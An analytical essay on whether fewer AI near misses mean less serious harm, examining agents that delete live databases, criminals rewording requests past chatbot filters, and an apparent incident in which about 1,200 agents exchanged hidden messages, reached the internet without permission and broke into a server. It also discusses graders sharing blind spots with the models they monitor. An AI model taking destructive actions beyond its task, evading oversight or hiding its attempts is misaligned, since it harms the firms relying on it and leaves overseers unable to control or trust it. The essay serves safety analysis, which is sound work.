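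Dung and Mai compare seven AI safety techniques with seven conditions in which such techniques might fail. They tentatively conclude that many would fail in the same conditions. Their analysis is theoretical, so it can't show how often this would happen. But engineers have long had similar doubts about ordinary software. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, call it unrealistic to assume that separately designed backup programs fail independently.

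OpenAI's monitoring may have a weakness of this kind. Its researchers used a GPT-5 model to grade the behaviour of other GPT-5 models. They reused graders that OpenAI had already validated, but a grader will miss errors caused by any blind spot it shares with the model it grades. A human reviewer might catch some of these errors. But *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who oversee AI can miss errors or fail to intervene effectively, and that some companies may give them responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

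Copies of the same model share their faults too. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing their data in a year. If the risks are independent, about one firm a year will lose its data. Now suppose instead that the firms all use identical agents, and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a software update that makes every agent delete its firm's data. The average is still one loss a year, but in 999 years out of 1,000 no firm loses its data, and in the other year they all do, with no earlier losses on their records.

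Copying also has advantages for safety. If a worn sling slips on one crane, the owner of another crane learns little about her own slings. If one copy of an agent misreads a command, though, the other copies will probably misread it too, so a single near miss can warn everyone who uses that model. The developer can then repair every copy it hosts at once, whereas British engineers had to fit automatic brakes at more than 12,000 signals. But a bad update spreads just as quickly, and the developer can't update copies that people run on their own computers.

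### Three cases

The conditions give different answers for different kinds of harm.

| | Coding agent deletes data | Deliberate misuse | Agent exceeds its authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared hazard class | Yes, for attempts to delete live data | Only for requests from people who would do harm | Plausible, but there has been no catastrophe to compare |
| Detection without reports | Good, if the cloud provider logs every deletion | Poor, because attackers hide | Uncertain, because agents may hide or alter evidence |
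| Known exposure | Yes, within each company | No, because nobody knows how many attackers there are | Partly, within each company |
| Fix removes the cause | Testable by replay | Often sends the attacker elsewhere | Hard to test |
| Stability | Models change, but the dangerous commands change slowly | Poor | Poor |
| Independent safeguards | Achievable with separate backups | Doubtful | Doubtful |

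### A coding agent that deletes data

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the agent tried to fix a login problem in a test environment by deleting a storage volume that it wrongly assumed was used only for tests.

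Several safeguards that could have prevented the loss were missing. The cloud provider didn't ask for confirmation, the agent's access key also worked outside the test environment, and the recent backups were on the same volume as the live data. One command therefore destroyed both, leaving PocketOS with a three-month-old backup. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some of the company's customers couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

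The agent's instructions did not prevent the deletion either. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* points out that safety rules in an agent's instructions are not enforceable controls. It also notes that PocketOS used standard tools, which suggests that other companies are exposed to the same fault.

A newer model made a similar mistake in July. Antipov (2026), in the Russian article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 confused a live environment with a test one and that backups saved only part of the data. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes another agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. We can't calculate a failure rate from these stories because nobody knows how many tasks such agents complete safely, but they do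 show that replacing the model didn't remove the hazard.

The reduction claim holds fairly well in this case, as long as companies count unrequested attempts to delete live data and reduce them by removing their causes, such as unclear labels on live and test systems. An attempt that a permission check blocks is the same kind of event as one that destroys a database, and the cloud provider can log both. Keeping backups where the agent can't reach them would also lower the chance of permanent loss, though it wouldn't change the number of attempts.

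Researchers could test this verdict directly, because permanent data loss is probably much more common than death at work. To detect a halving of losses, they would need about 92 expected losses in each of two groups of firms before one group received the fix. A large cloud provider might have enough customers for this. The reduction claim would look much weaker if attempts halved in the group with the fix but losses fell no more than in the other group. It would also look much weaker if most losses came from commands the log didn't record as attempts to delete data.

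### Deliberate misuse

In the second case, a criminal asks a chatbot for help with an attack that could shut down a hospital. A near miss here is a request that could have led to deaths if the safeguards hadn't blocked it. Suppose a company blocks 1,000 such requests a month, 990 from curious people who would never attack anyone and 10 from one criminal gang. If the company adds a stern warning that stops 900 of the requests from curious people, near misses fall by 90% but the risk doesn't change. If the gang then finds a wording that the filter doesn't recognise, near misses fall further and the risk rises.

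A better filter might still stop a criminal with little skill and no alternative, but skilled attackers have more options. Ansari finds that no current way of monitoring or controlling deployed AI systems is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself. Someone who can retrain a model can also remove the safeguards built into it, although controls outside the model may survive. The number of blocked requests on one company's service doesn't measure what people do with copies on their own computers.

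The claim that reducing near misses reduces serious harm is therefore weak for deliberate misuse and holds mainly for opportunists. It would be more credible if skilled testers imitating attackers needed much longer to get useful help after a fix, and if attacks involving any AI model became rarer. A fall in attacks using one company's model wouldn't be enough, because the attackers may have switched to another. If blocked requests fell while victims kept finding attacks that used the same model, the company should conclude that its filter was missing the attackers' requests.

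### An agent that exceeds its authority

The worst outcome in the third case might be an agent that takes control of a power grid and causes many deaths. The break-in at Hugging Face was far less serious, but it followed warnings. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team saw an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to the server failure in July did not know that the agents had been using the server as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* adds that the company called the incident as much a failure of alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) as of security.

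This makes it plausible that smaller breaches of authority are precursors of larger ones. But the evidence has the same bias as other accident investigations, because nobody has counted the AI companies whose agents left similar messages but never broke into anything.

The agents also had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI (2026) claims that those products' guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That is encouraging, but it is easier to show that a guardrail would detect a known attack than a new one.

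Even an accurate count of near misses would be hard to interpret. About 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised exchange of messages, but they shared information and many were copies of one model. They may therefore amount to little more than a single observation, from which we could learn almost nothing about the chance of a catastrophe per near miss. If they were 1,200 independent near misses without a catastrophe, that chance would probably be below 1 in 400.

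Replay doesn't solve the problem of rare events either. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including such a failure. If the failure depends on a new ability that older conversations never required, even a larger replay might miss it.

Nobody has shown that fewer unauthorised acts by AI agents mean a lower risk of catastrophic harm. The count could fall because agents have stopped looking for ways around their restrictions, because they hide their attempts better, or because engineers have blocked the routes they used. A firm should still block every route it finds, since an agent can't shut down a power grid it has no connection to. But it shouldn't treat a lower count as proof that the next model is safe.

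The case for the reduction claim would be stronger if independent investigators found that, in tests agents couldn't distinguish from real work, the agents no longer looked for forbidden routes, including those engineers had left open. The result would also have to hold for several successive models. If agents again found a new route within days of a repair, as they did in July, that would be strong evidence that the repair had reduced the count without removing the cause.
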